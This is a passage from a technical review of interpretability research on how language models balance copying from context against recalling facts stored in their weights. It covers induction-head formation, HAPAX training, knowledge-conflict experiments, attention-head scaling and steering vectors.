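The strategy that replaces copying combines recall with information from the context. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, call it context-constrained in-weights learning. The weights supply the association, and the context narrows down the possible labels. This strategy competes with copying but also shares parts of its circuit. In their set-up, copying could not develop quickly without the slow growth of this strategy. Removing a shared component would damage both, so it is harder to use ablation to tell whether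 a component serves copying or recall.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve circuits. They studied kernel machines, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, on a task where the model has to infer a linear function from examples. The full memorising solution depends on detailed statistics of the training tasks, and the model learns the simplest parts of that solution first. Those parts also work well on new tasks, so on this account the model generalises while its memorising is still incomplete, then gets worse on new tasks as it learns more detail. However, memorising a set of training tasks is different from memorising rare tokens.

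In some settings, the change is abrupt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a network that moves through a series of discrete strategies, each visible as a plateau in the training loss, and that skips memorisation under some conditions.

In language models trained on text, copying doesn't seem to rise and fall just once. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models during pretraining on eight sentiment and topic datasets, using prompts whose examples had flipped labels, such as "negative" for positive texts. A model that follows the examples should flip its answers. The models often switched back and forth between the flipped labels and the ones they had memorised. On the IMDB dataset, small models consistently kept to the memorised labels, while large ones often followed the examples.

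### Rare tokens provide the gradient for induction

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the data affect this competition in a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. In the task, each common token has a usual partner that the weights can store. Rare tokens have no stored partner, so the model can predict what follows them only with an induction circuit. A common token can also have an unusual partner in a particular text. In computer science books, for example, "Turing" often follows "Alan", but sometimes "Baker" does.

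Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with a rare token, and $f_v$ the share of common-token queries where the partner is an unusual one. Stored pairs solve the rest, and the model learns them first. After that, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to approximately

$$\nabla_{\text{after}} \approx \bigl(f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v\bigr)\,\nabla_{\text{before}}.$$

If 10% of queries involve rare tokens and 5% of the remaining queries have unusual partners, the factor is 0.145, so the circuit gets about a seventh of the gradient it would otherwise get. If both shares were zero, it would get almost none. Burstiness increases the gradient. When the relevant pair occurs three times in a long context instead of once, the gradient is about three times as large.

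This agrees with the Omniglot results, where rare classes, bursty sequences and changing labels all favoured copying. But the model memorises first here, whereas copying came first in the long Omniglot runs. A likely reason is that memorising is unusually easy in the newer task, because the embeddings are fixed and perpendicular and the model learns all common pairs together. The Omniglot model has to learn to recognise images from 1,600 classes.

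The theory also gives rare tokens new embeddings in every batch so that the model can't memorise them. It therefore explains how rare tokens help an induction circuit form, but not how well the finished circuit copies a real rare token, whose vectors may be poorly trained.

### A task with a generic answer and a specific one

Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, designed a task where the stored answer and the copied answer differ. The text uses 65 distinct characters, with transition probabilities taken from Shakespeare, plus one extra token for a generic answer. One character is the trigger. Each sequence has its own correct answer, drawn at random. The token after each trigger is either that answer or the generic token, with probability 0.5 each. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model has to predict the next token.

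Suppose the trigger is "q". In one sequence, either "m" or the generic token follows each "q". In another, either "x" or the same generic token does. The link from "q" to the generic token is the same in every sequence, so the weights can store it. The link from "q" to "m" holds in only one sequence, so the model has to get it from the context. The generic token is like "the" after "to", while the correct answer, "m", is like a name that matters only in the current text.

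A two-layer transformer first learned to predict the generic token with high probability. It then developed an induction head more slowly, and ended up giving the generic token a probability of about 0.5. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the correct answer to about 0.98.

The layer had evidently stored the generic answer. The induction head attended to earlier positions where the correct answer followed the trigger, but not to those where the generic token did. In a model trained without the generic token, the corresponding head attended to everything that followed a trigger, and it became selective after further training with the generic token.

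However, removing the layer does not make the model better at its training task. Half the training answers were generic, so 0.5 was the right probability for both kinds of answer. The 0.98 counts as an improvement only because the test excludes generic answers.

### Why the feed-forward layer learns first

The theoretical explanation builds on Bietti and colleagues (2023), who studied the task without the generic token. Their model also learned which characters usually follow each other before developing an induction head. Chen and colleagues assume a previous-token head and analyse a single attention layer and a linear feed-forward layer whose weights start at zero.

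The feed-forward layer receives the same last token, the trigger, in every sequence. The answer is generic about half the time, and each of those sequences strengthens the association between the trigger and the generic answer. Attention starts out spread evenly over the whole context, so it passes on a mixture of characters that changes from sequence to sequence and is much more weakly linked to the generic answer.

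After one gradient step, the generic token's lead over the other tokens is approximately

$$\text{feed-forward: } \eta_f\,\alpha, \qquad\qquad \text{attention: } \frac{\eta_v\,\alpha}{N},$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability of the generic token, $N$ is the number of ordinary tokens, and $\eta_f$ and $\eta_v$ are the step sizes. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $N = 65$, these are 0.5 and 0.008 per unit of step size. Random variation between sequences can easily hide the smaller signal. The attention layer needs a number of training sequences roughly proportional to $N$ to learn the association reliably, while the feed-forward layer needs far fewer.

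The query-key matrix has no gradient in the first step. Once the feed-forward layer has learned the generic answer, the next step makes attention give more weight to positions after the trigger and, among those, more to the correct answer than to the generic one. Chen and colleagues prove this for unlimited data and steps near the start of training. The proof doesn't cover the full two-layer model in the experiment, but it predicts the same order of learning.

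The generic association can also be stored outside the feed-forward layer. In a transformer trained without feed-forward layers, the value matrix of an attention head stored it in one weak direction. Removing that direction recovered the correct predictions if the generic answer was not too frequent.

### "Madrid is located in"

Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Pythia-1B. They used LASER (Sharma et al., 2023), which replaces a weight matrix with a version that keeps only its strongest directions. They applied it to feed-forward weights and gave the model the prompt "Madrid is located in".

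| Next token | Full model | After rank reduction |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| "Spain" | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| "a" | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| "southern" | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| "northern" | 0.021 | 0.046 |

"Spain" became more likely partly because probabilities must add up to one. "The" and "a" together fell from 0.568 to 0.029, which left 2.25 times as much probability for everything else. If the other logits had kept their relative sizes, "Spain" would have risen to about 0.18, but it reached 0.30, so its logit also rose relative to most of the others. "Southern" and "northern" increased by about as much as the rescaling predicts.

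"The" is also a reasonable answer. The full model continues with "the north of Spain", so it had the fact available but started with an article. The researchers note that when the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of", the model predicts "Spain" without any change to its weights.

Pythia-1B's training checkpoints show the same order as the small task. The model began to give "the" a high probability after about 10 steps and learned "Spain" later. On sentences like the earlier John and Mary example, it consistently predicted "the" between 10 and 1,000 steps and began to prefer the right name after about 2,000.

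Whether these results show that feed-forward layers store associations and attention handles the context depends on how the researchers define the two categories. They call a prediction a distributional association if it depends only on the last token, and in-context reasoning if it combines several tokens. Predicting "Spain" counts as in-context reasoning because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "is located in". But "Spain" does not occur in the prompt, so the model can only get it from its weights, which is parametric recall in the terms used for Einstein and the Space Needle.

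Rank reduction here separates a common bigram from a fact, but both are stored in the weights, so the result doesn't distinguish copying from memorising. It also doesn't show that the fact is stored in attention, because most of the feed-forward network remains. Geva et al. and Meng et al. found that feed-forward layers at the subject's last token contribute to this kind of answer.

Rank reduction also helps inconsistently on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, it raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% with one worked example in the prompt. With the usual eight examples, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.0% to 53.8%.

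### Training without a reward for induction

Ablation can show that a finished model depends on a component, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it can't show that the component's formation produced an ability. Researchers have to intervene during training to show that. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called HAPAX, named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

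They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the Pile for 20,000 steps. They trained one normally. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a bigram that had already occurred in the context. The model could still read these tokens, but it didn't learn from predicting them. This excluded 31.7% of tokens, far more than the 6.4% that Arora and colleagues counted, because the rule applied to common bigrams as well as rare ones.

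HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also discourages repetition. At the second "ison" in the bistro passage, the loss would ignore the next token if it were "Ber", but would count any token that hadn't followed "ison" before. An induction head would therefore be wrong every time the loss counted. The HAPAX model did become worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

When a sequence of 25 random tokens was repeated, it copied the tokens verbatim with 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model. Of the 19 tasks that required taking the answer from the prompt and showed a significant difference, it did worse on 17. Six of the ten heads that best matched the induction pattern lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, and the ten had an average score of 40%, compared with 61% in the ordinary model.

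Şahin and colleagues also tested tasks that require a new answer, with five examples in the prompt. The two models differed significantly on 21 of these tasks, and the HAPAX model did better on 13 of them. Four of those 13 tasks involved translating single words into English. The table shows both models' accuracy, in percent, on the other 17 of the 21 tasks.

| HAPAX better | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary better | Ordinary | HAPAX |
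|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | News topic | 34.5 | 7.4 |
| Landmark to country | 32.8 | 36.5 | Sentiment | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| Park to country | 12.2 | 16.9 | Person to occupation | 18.3 | 4.6 |
| National parks | 16.4 | 21.7 | Person to instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 | CommonsenseQA | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Singular to plural | 62.0 | 77.1 | Capitalise whole word | 79.1 | 62.2 |
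| Next item | 10.7 | 27.6 | Capitalise second letter | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| Capitalise first letter | 38.5 | 68.6 | Capitalise last letter | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| Antonym | 1.0 | 2.2 | | | |

Several of the tasks on the left require facts stored in the weights, such as the capital of a country. The HAPAX model did better on these even though it learned from about 28 billion tokens instead of 40 billion. So weaker copying need not reduce recall, at least for fairly well-known facts.

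Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the answer often appears among the examples and the ordinary model can copy it. When the researchers removed examples that contained the answer, the HAPAX model did better than the ordinary model on 20 of the 21 tasks where the difference was significant. But this control favours a model that avoids repetition, because in a task with only two labels, every remaining example would show the wrong one.

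The experiment also changes the interpretation of Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the gain from a longer context. For the HAPAX model, this gain became negative when measured over all tokens. On tokens that induction could not predict, the HAPAX model gained slightly more from context than the ordinary one, and the gain grew gradually rather than abruptly. Much of the sudden improvement in ordinary models therefore seems to come from literal copying.

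Some induction heads developed even when training did not reward them, probably because models need previous-token heads for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer with such heads into an untrained model, some later heads attended weakly in the induction pattern, and the highest score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

A stricter version of HAPAX also masked pairs of similar tokens, such as "National" with and without a leading space. It masked 52.5% of tokens and reduced verbatim copying by 89%. It did even better at translation, but worse than the ordinary model on most of the other tasks that need a new answer. It had learned from only 19 billion tokens, so the reduced training signal may partly explain the weaker results.

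### Longer contexts in training

HAPAX changes which tokens count in the loss, while a longer context window changes how often the answer is available to copy. The main claim of *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) is that models store less in their weights when the training context supplies more of the information they need.

The researchers trained models with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens from long books, varying only the context window length. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions without supporting text peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens and then declined. Performance on a set of language-understanding tasks peaked at the same length, while prediction of ordinary text peaked at about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four model sizes.

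These results are consistent with less memorising, but they don't establish it. The best window may depend partly on the length of the test questions, as the researchers acknowledge. The questions also cover general knowledge and common sense, so they reveal little about how well the model recalls rare facts.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights on questions from four subject areas. Each training prompt contained eight documents, and the researchers varied how many came from the same subject area as the question. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test prompt contained helpful documents and worse when it contained none. Since the number of documents stayed the same, the amount of text alone can't explain the difference.

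A short proof shows why such a shift is possible. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about the training task that the weights must hold for a model with context length $k$ to keep its error at or below $\rho$. For any longer context $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho),$$

because a model with the longer context can always ignore the extra text. The proof shows that the weights could hold less, not that training makes them do so.

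As the context window grew, the gradients did move in this direction, becoming smaller in the feed-forward layers relative to the attention layers. To test whether this matters, the researchers fine-tuned only one kind of layer at a time. Models with trained feed-forward layers did better without documents, and models with trained attention layers did better with helpful ones. This is stronger evidence than the gradient measurements because the experiment changed which layers were trained. But it only covers fine-tuning on exam questions, and a long window might affect rare names differently in pretraining. A longer window contains more repeated names to copy, but when a name occurs only once in a book, the model still has to recall it from its weights.

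Longer contexts made small models trained on artificial tasks rely more on the examples for bit and string operations, but not for single-digit arithmetic. The researchers think that models rely on the context only when doing so is easier than learning the rule.

### When copying appears in pretraining

Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) used a harder test and found that copying emerged much later. They gave a 162-million-parameter model 50 sequences of random tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, and counted an answer as correct if the model copied that sequence's last six tokens.

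The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy remained low until 10 billion and rose sharply at about 15 billion. The in-context learning measure from Olsson and colleagues had already stopped improving at about 1.85 billion. So a model can benefit a lot from context in ordinary text and still fail to copy unfamiliar sequences reliably. For rare names, the random-token copying test is probably more relevant than the in-context learning measure.

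Lv and colleagues compare this delay to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The comparison is loose, because a language model in pretraining hasn't fitted all its data, and copying random tokens is a different task from the one it trains on.

When models learned to copy depended more on the number of weight updates than on the amount of text. Models with batches of 32, 64 and 128 sequences per processor all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although those with the largest batches had by then used four times as many tokens as those with the smallest. Models learned to copy earlier with a higher learning rate or with dropout, which randomly disables some attention connections during training. With dropout, copying rose sharply at 10 billion tokens instead of 15 billion.

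Increasing the batch size could delay copying but improve recall of facts. Lv and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues (2024) suggesting that large batches help a model acquire factual knowledge.

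## What models do when the context contradicts a stored fact

A trained model can usually both copy and recall, but the two often produce the same token, so it is rarely clear from ordinary text which one the model used. Researchers therefore write prompts for which copying and recall give different answers. The prompt makes a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model will answer "London" if it copies and "Warsaw" if it recalls the fact.

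If each city is a single token, the log of the odds between the two answers is the difference between their logits:

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{London})}{p(\text{Warsaw})} = z_{\text{London}} - z_{\text{Warsaw}}.$$

Researchers can split this difference into contributions from individual heads and layers, as with any logit. But they can't tell from the difference alone which of its two terms has changed. If a model answers "London" more often for one country than for another, it may be copying more strongly or recalling more weakly.

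### Common countries and rare capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 models and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights, and checked which city appeared in each answer. Pythia was trained on the Pile, so they could also count how often each name occurred in the training data.

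The models gave a country's real capital more often when the country was more common in training, as expected if training stores common facts more strongly. More surprisingly, they were less likely to copy a false capital if it was common in training. For instance, they copied "Palikir" more readily than "Beijing". Differences between countries can't explain this, because the prompts pair every country with every false capital.

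If the output layer's bias toward common tokens determined the outcome, "Beijing" should have had the advantage. Beijing's strong association with China may make the model less likely to use the name for Poland, but the study didn't test this. "Palikir" is probably several tokens long, so the result concerns a rare name more than a rare token.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the test in September 2026 on 31 models, including Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. Larger models again tended to give the stored answer more often, though this varied a lot between model families. A country's frequency had a clear effect in 17 of the 31 models but none in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that these two models, whose training data ran to 36 trillion tokens, may store facts about even rare countries well. They also note that their frequencies came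 from a general word list, which may not match the training data. A simpler possible explanation is that, with this question format, the two models gave the stored capital on only 0.0% and 2.1% of prompts in a sample, so frequency could have little measurable effect.

Those low rates depended on the wording. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" instead of a question, the same two models gave the stored capital about 95% of the time. With the plain ending "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B did so 71% of the time. This is odd if induction heads decide the answer, because the plain ending exactly repeats the words before "London" and should make them most likely to copy it.

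Other small changes also had large effects:

- Stating the false capital twice instead of once raised copying to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model.
- Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated biology before the question raised copying from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 38.8 percentage points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model.
- Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage in support of it increased copying in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

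A copying rate from one prompt format therefore says little about a model's general preference for context or memory.

### Scaling a single attention head

Yu and her colleagues also looked for heads that favour one answer. They measured each head's direct contribution to the logit difference by taking the dot product of its output with the difference between the two cities' output vectors. In Pythia-1.4B, head 7 in layer 15 consistently favoured the stored capital. They called it a memory head, and heads that favour the false capital in-context heads.

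Multiplying the memory head's value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of prompts on which the model gave the false capital from 26% to 86.2%, and lowered the share on which it gave the real one from 43% to 4%. Before the change, the model gave neither city on nearly a third of prompts. The intervention also removed the effect of training frequency.

A negative factor reverses a head's output rather than just switching the head off, so a head that raised the logit of "Warsaw" now lowers it. The result shows that one head can control the answer, but not that the model normally depends on this head to recall it.

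Shifting the model's answers toward the stored fact was harder. Amplifying the memory head raised the share of answers that named the real capital only from 43% to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention alone may not be enough, since feed-forward layers hold much of the factual information.

The memory head also seems to be specific to geography. Its value-output map mostly promotes geographical words. When the researchers applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact, the model gave both the stored answer and the answer from the context less often, and gave other answers more often.

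### Where the two answers compete

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 CounterFact prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". It included only facts with single-token answers that the model got right without the false statement. GPT-2 Small ranked the false answer above the true one on 96% of prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so on about 70%.

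Researchers compared the two answers across layers by passing intermediate vectors through the output layer and reading off both logits. In early layers of GPT-2, the stored answer was most visible at the subject ("iPhone") and the false one from the context at its own position ("Google"). At the final position, both logits grew from below 1 in early layers to around 15 in the last, and the false answer's logit was higher after the fifth layer. Attention layers contributed more to this difference than feed-forward layers did.

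Several heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly promoted the false answer. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 provided about 70% of the total push against it. The first is the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied. Both heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did little to raise the logit of "Apple". Removing them reduced the share of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

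The researchers then multiplied the attention that these two heads paid to the false answer by five, which raised the share of stored answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Multiplying by five pushes any attention weight above 0.2 past 1, which never happens in normal operation, so the experiment shows what the heads can do but not what they usually do. Still, it suggests that suppressing the copied token can make a model return to a stored fact, even if the model doesn't recall that fact any more strongly.

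The context can also weaken recall itself. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) studied models that process both text and images. When they blocked attention from an entity's name to the false statement, the models shifted towards the stored answer. Most of this shift disappeared when they also fixed the feed-forward outputs at the name to their values from the unblocked run. Attention to the false statement therefore seems to reduce how much information about the entity the feed-forward layers add.

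For entities in pictures, this suppression apparently comes too late, because the model takes more layers to identify them. Gemma-3-12B gave the stored country for 2% of buildings named in the text and 83% of buildings shown in an image. The difference was much smaller for most other facts and almost absent in Gemma-3-27B. Where the effect does occur, treating a prediction as the sum of separate copying and recall contributions is too simple, because copying changes how much recall contributes.

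### Heads that swap roles

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) argues that conflicts arise in later layers, where memory heads and context heads bring in inconsistent information. Removing some heads increased the use of stored answers by 44.0%, and removing others increased the use of answers from the context by 38.5%. This suggests that each head has a fixed role.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the roles of attention heads depend on the prompt. They compared a single false sentence with a longer, coherent passage that gives evidence for the false answer. In Gemma-2b, they removed heads one at a time and measured the change in each answer's probability. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer on the short prompts.

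| Head removed | False answer, one sentence | False answer, passage | Stored answer, one sentence | Stored answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

On the short prompts, all four heads made the false answer less likely, since removing them raised its probability. With the longer passage, the last two heads made it more likely. The paper calls all four "context heads", which is confusing because removing them on the short prompts favours the context. A persuasive passage is a bigger change than a slight rewording, but the facts and the competing answers stayed the same.

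Intervening on more components didn't always increase the effect. On the longer passages, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 after intervening on the best component, 0.24 with the best three, and only 0.14 with the best ten. Li and colleagues think this happens because changing an early layer alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

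Their method accounts for this by selecting heads whose scaling has a consistent effect across prompt types. It runs the model twice, saving these heads' outputs in the first run and adding scaled copies in the second. Its success shows that some heads are more consistent than others. But researchers who call a head a "memory head" should specify the prompts they tested it on.

### Steering towards copying or recall

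In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) changed a whole internal vector instead of a single head. They used three instruction-tuned models: Gemma2-2B, OLMo-2-1B and T5Gemma-2B, which has a separate encoder and decoder.

First, they wrote pairs of sentences for facts covering 27 kinds of relation. One sentence in each pair stated a false fact, for example that Elkhorn Ridge is in the Americas, although it is in Antarctica. The other mentioned the Americas in an unrelated statement about seeds. They averaged the model's vectors over each kind of sentence and took the difference:

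$$v = \bar h_{\text{unrelated}} - \bar h_{\text{false fact}}, \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ should make the model treat the context as irrelevant and recall the answer, while adding a negative multiple should make it copy the answer from the context. The tests used PopQA and another set of questions about entities, and included only questions for which the models could produce both answers.

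With $\alpha = 30$, Gemma2-2B went from almost never giving the stored answer on PopQA to giving it up to 66% of the time. T5Gemma-2B peaked at about 74% and OLMo-2-1B at 25%. To test the reverse, the researchers used vague sentences that merely mentioned a false answer, which the models normally ignored. With $\alpha = -3$, Gemma2-2B copied up to 34% of these answers and OLMo-2-1B up to 15%.

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, although recall had the higher peak success rate in these two models. Inducing copying took a smaller multiple and did little damage to the model's fluency, whereas inducing recall sharply raised perplexity. Copying could also be induced by changing the vector at the subject, the false answer or the last token, but recall returned only when they changed it at the false answer.

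The difference in position is the most convincing part. The difference between 30 and 3 is harder to interpret, because $v$ has a different length in each layer and the best layers for recall were earlier than those for copying. Every prompt also included an instruction to copy the answer if the context contained it, which may have made copying easier to trigger.

When the steering vector restored recall, later layers attended less to the false answer and more to the subject, and the stored answer then became more probable. This fits the findings in GPT-2 and Pythia, where heads suppressed the false answer by attending to it. In both cases, the intervention interfered with copying rather than strengthening the stored fact. A steering vector presumably can't make a model recall a fact that its weights don't hold.

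### Massive values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, looked for a more general separation between using context and using stored knowledge. In many recent models, a few dimensions of the query and key vectors have far larger values than the rest. The researchers call a dimension massive if its size over the whole text is more than five times the average for its head. They found these massive values in models that encode positions by rotating queries and keys, but not in GPT-2, which encodes positions differently.

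The researchers replaced the largest values with an average while the model read the prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after this change on three tasks: finding a short code hidden in up to 128 tokens of text, classifying film reviews, and answering yes-or-no questions about which country a city is in.

| Model | Hidden code | Film reviews | City facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 100 → 2.0 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 99.7 → 76.4 |
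| Llama3-8B | 100 → 9.0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 99.4 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 → 9.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Replacing small values instead had almost no effect. The contrast between the first and last columns overstates how much more massive values matter for context than for recall. Guessing on the city questions would give about 50%, so the models lost roughly a quarter to a half of their advantage over guessing. Film reviews are either positive or negative, so an accuracy of 2% to 11% is well below chance, and the models must often have failed to give a usable answer. Llama3-8B's output on this task was highly repetitive.

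The researchers also told models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom and asked whether it was still in the United States. Intact Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% on such questions, and both scored higher after the disruption, which is consistent with the false context losing its influence. But the model can't copy the answer, "yes" or "no", from the false statement, so the test measures use of the context in general, not copying specifically. Massive values also can't be necessary for copying in every model, because GPT-2 has induction heads without them.

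### Entropy neurons

Entropy neurons, which adjust a model's confidence without favouring particular tokens, have a smaller effect. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) held 12 such neurons at their average activation in the last layer of Phi-1.5, which has about a billion weights. They used prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", choosing false answers to which the model assigned a very low probability.

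When researchers held Phi-1.5's entropy neurons fixed, the model switched to the copied answer on 2.5% of the prompts where it had given neither the copied nor the recalled answer, compared with 0.3% when they held random neurons fixed. On prompts where it had recalled the fact, it switched on only 0.4%, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. So in this model, entropy neurons mostly held back copying when recall had not produced the answer.

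Tighidet and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B switched to copying in 6.2% of cases, GPT-2 in 3.3% and Pythia-1.4B in 2%. The neurons they tested had a larger overall effect than about 99% of random sets of neurons in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only about 92% in Pythia-1.4B and Mistral-7B. These neurons seem to influence the choice between copying and recall when it is close, rather than determine it.

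### What conflicts can reveal about rare answers

A model with a weakly stored fact usually copies the false answer from the context, but this need not mean that it copies rare associations better. Fouilhé and her co-authors also tested the models' recall without any false statement in the prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights named the right author for 0% of the books, so when they repeated a false author, they had hardly any stored knowledge that could have produced the right one. Models with at least 1.4 billion weights recalled at least 85% of capitals and official languages, so those prompts did test a choice between the copied answer and the stored one.

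Ortu, Farahani, Paraselli and their co-authors all tested only facts that the models could recall. This makes sense for studying a conflict, but it excludes the rare associations for which a model most needs the context. Ortu and colleagues also excluded answers longer than one token, which removed most unusual names.

None of these experiments isolates rare output tokens. The preference for "Palikir" over "Beijing" comes closest, and it suggests that a rare name isn't always harder to copy. To separate the effect of a name's frequency from that of its tokens' frequency, researchers would need false answers that have the same number of tokens and are similar in meaning, but differ in how common their tokens are.

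### From conflicts to ordinary text

In ordinary text, the context and the weights usually support the same answer, or only one of them can supply it. An effect that changes which answer the model prefers in a conflict may therefore make no visible difference there. Suppose the right token starts with a probability of 1%, copying adds 8 to its logit, and recall adds 7 for a well-known fact or 1 for an obscure one. In a conflict, both answers start out equally likely, but copying adds its 8 to the false answer while recall still adds to the right one. The table shows the effect of reducing copying's contribution from 8 to 6. For the conflicts, the percentages are the false answer's share of the two answers' combined probability.

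| Situation | Before | After weakening copying |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, well-known fact: false answer | 73% | 27% |
| Conflict, obscure fact: false answer | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Context agrees with a well-known fact: right answer | 99.997% | 99.98% |
| Context supplies an obscure fact: right answer | 98.8% | 91.7% |

For a well-known fact, the same change in copying reverses the outcome when the context contradicts the fact but has almost no effect when the context agrees with it. For an obscure fact, the change makes little difference in a conflict but raises the error rate in ordinary text from about 1% to 8%. Conflict prompts are therefore most sensitive to changes in copying when the fact is well known, which is when predictions in ordinary text depend on copying least. The example treats the contributions of copying and recall as independent, but the experiments with blocked attention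 suggest they are not.

It is also unclear whether a true statement in the context weakens recall as a false one seems to. If attention suppresses stored information only when the context contradicts it, results from false statements would underestimate recall in ordinary text. If attention suppresses it whenever the context provides an answer, a model could depend on copying even for facts it has stored.

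Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, come closer to the ordinary case. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on well-known topics, wrote 12 questions about each, and made versions that replaced the real people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones. A model can use both the document and its weights when given the original text, but only the document when given the invented version, which makes no false claims about real entities for the model to reject.

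All nine models did worse on the invented versions when questions required some reasoning and their answers changed with the names or numbers. Even on questions whose answer the document states directly, accuracy fell for some models, by 7.0 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 9.3 for OLMo-3-7B-Think. When models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the original, so they were evidently not just recalling the stored answer.

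The drop on direct questions suggests that familiarity helps even when the answer is in the text. One reason could be that recall normally adds to the right answer's logit, as in the third row of the table. Another could be that models process unfamiliar names less accurately, perhaps because the tokeniser splits them into unusual sequences. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because replacing a real name with an invented one both removes the stored fact and changes the tokens.
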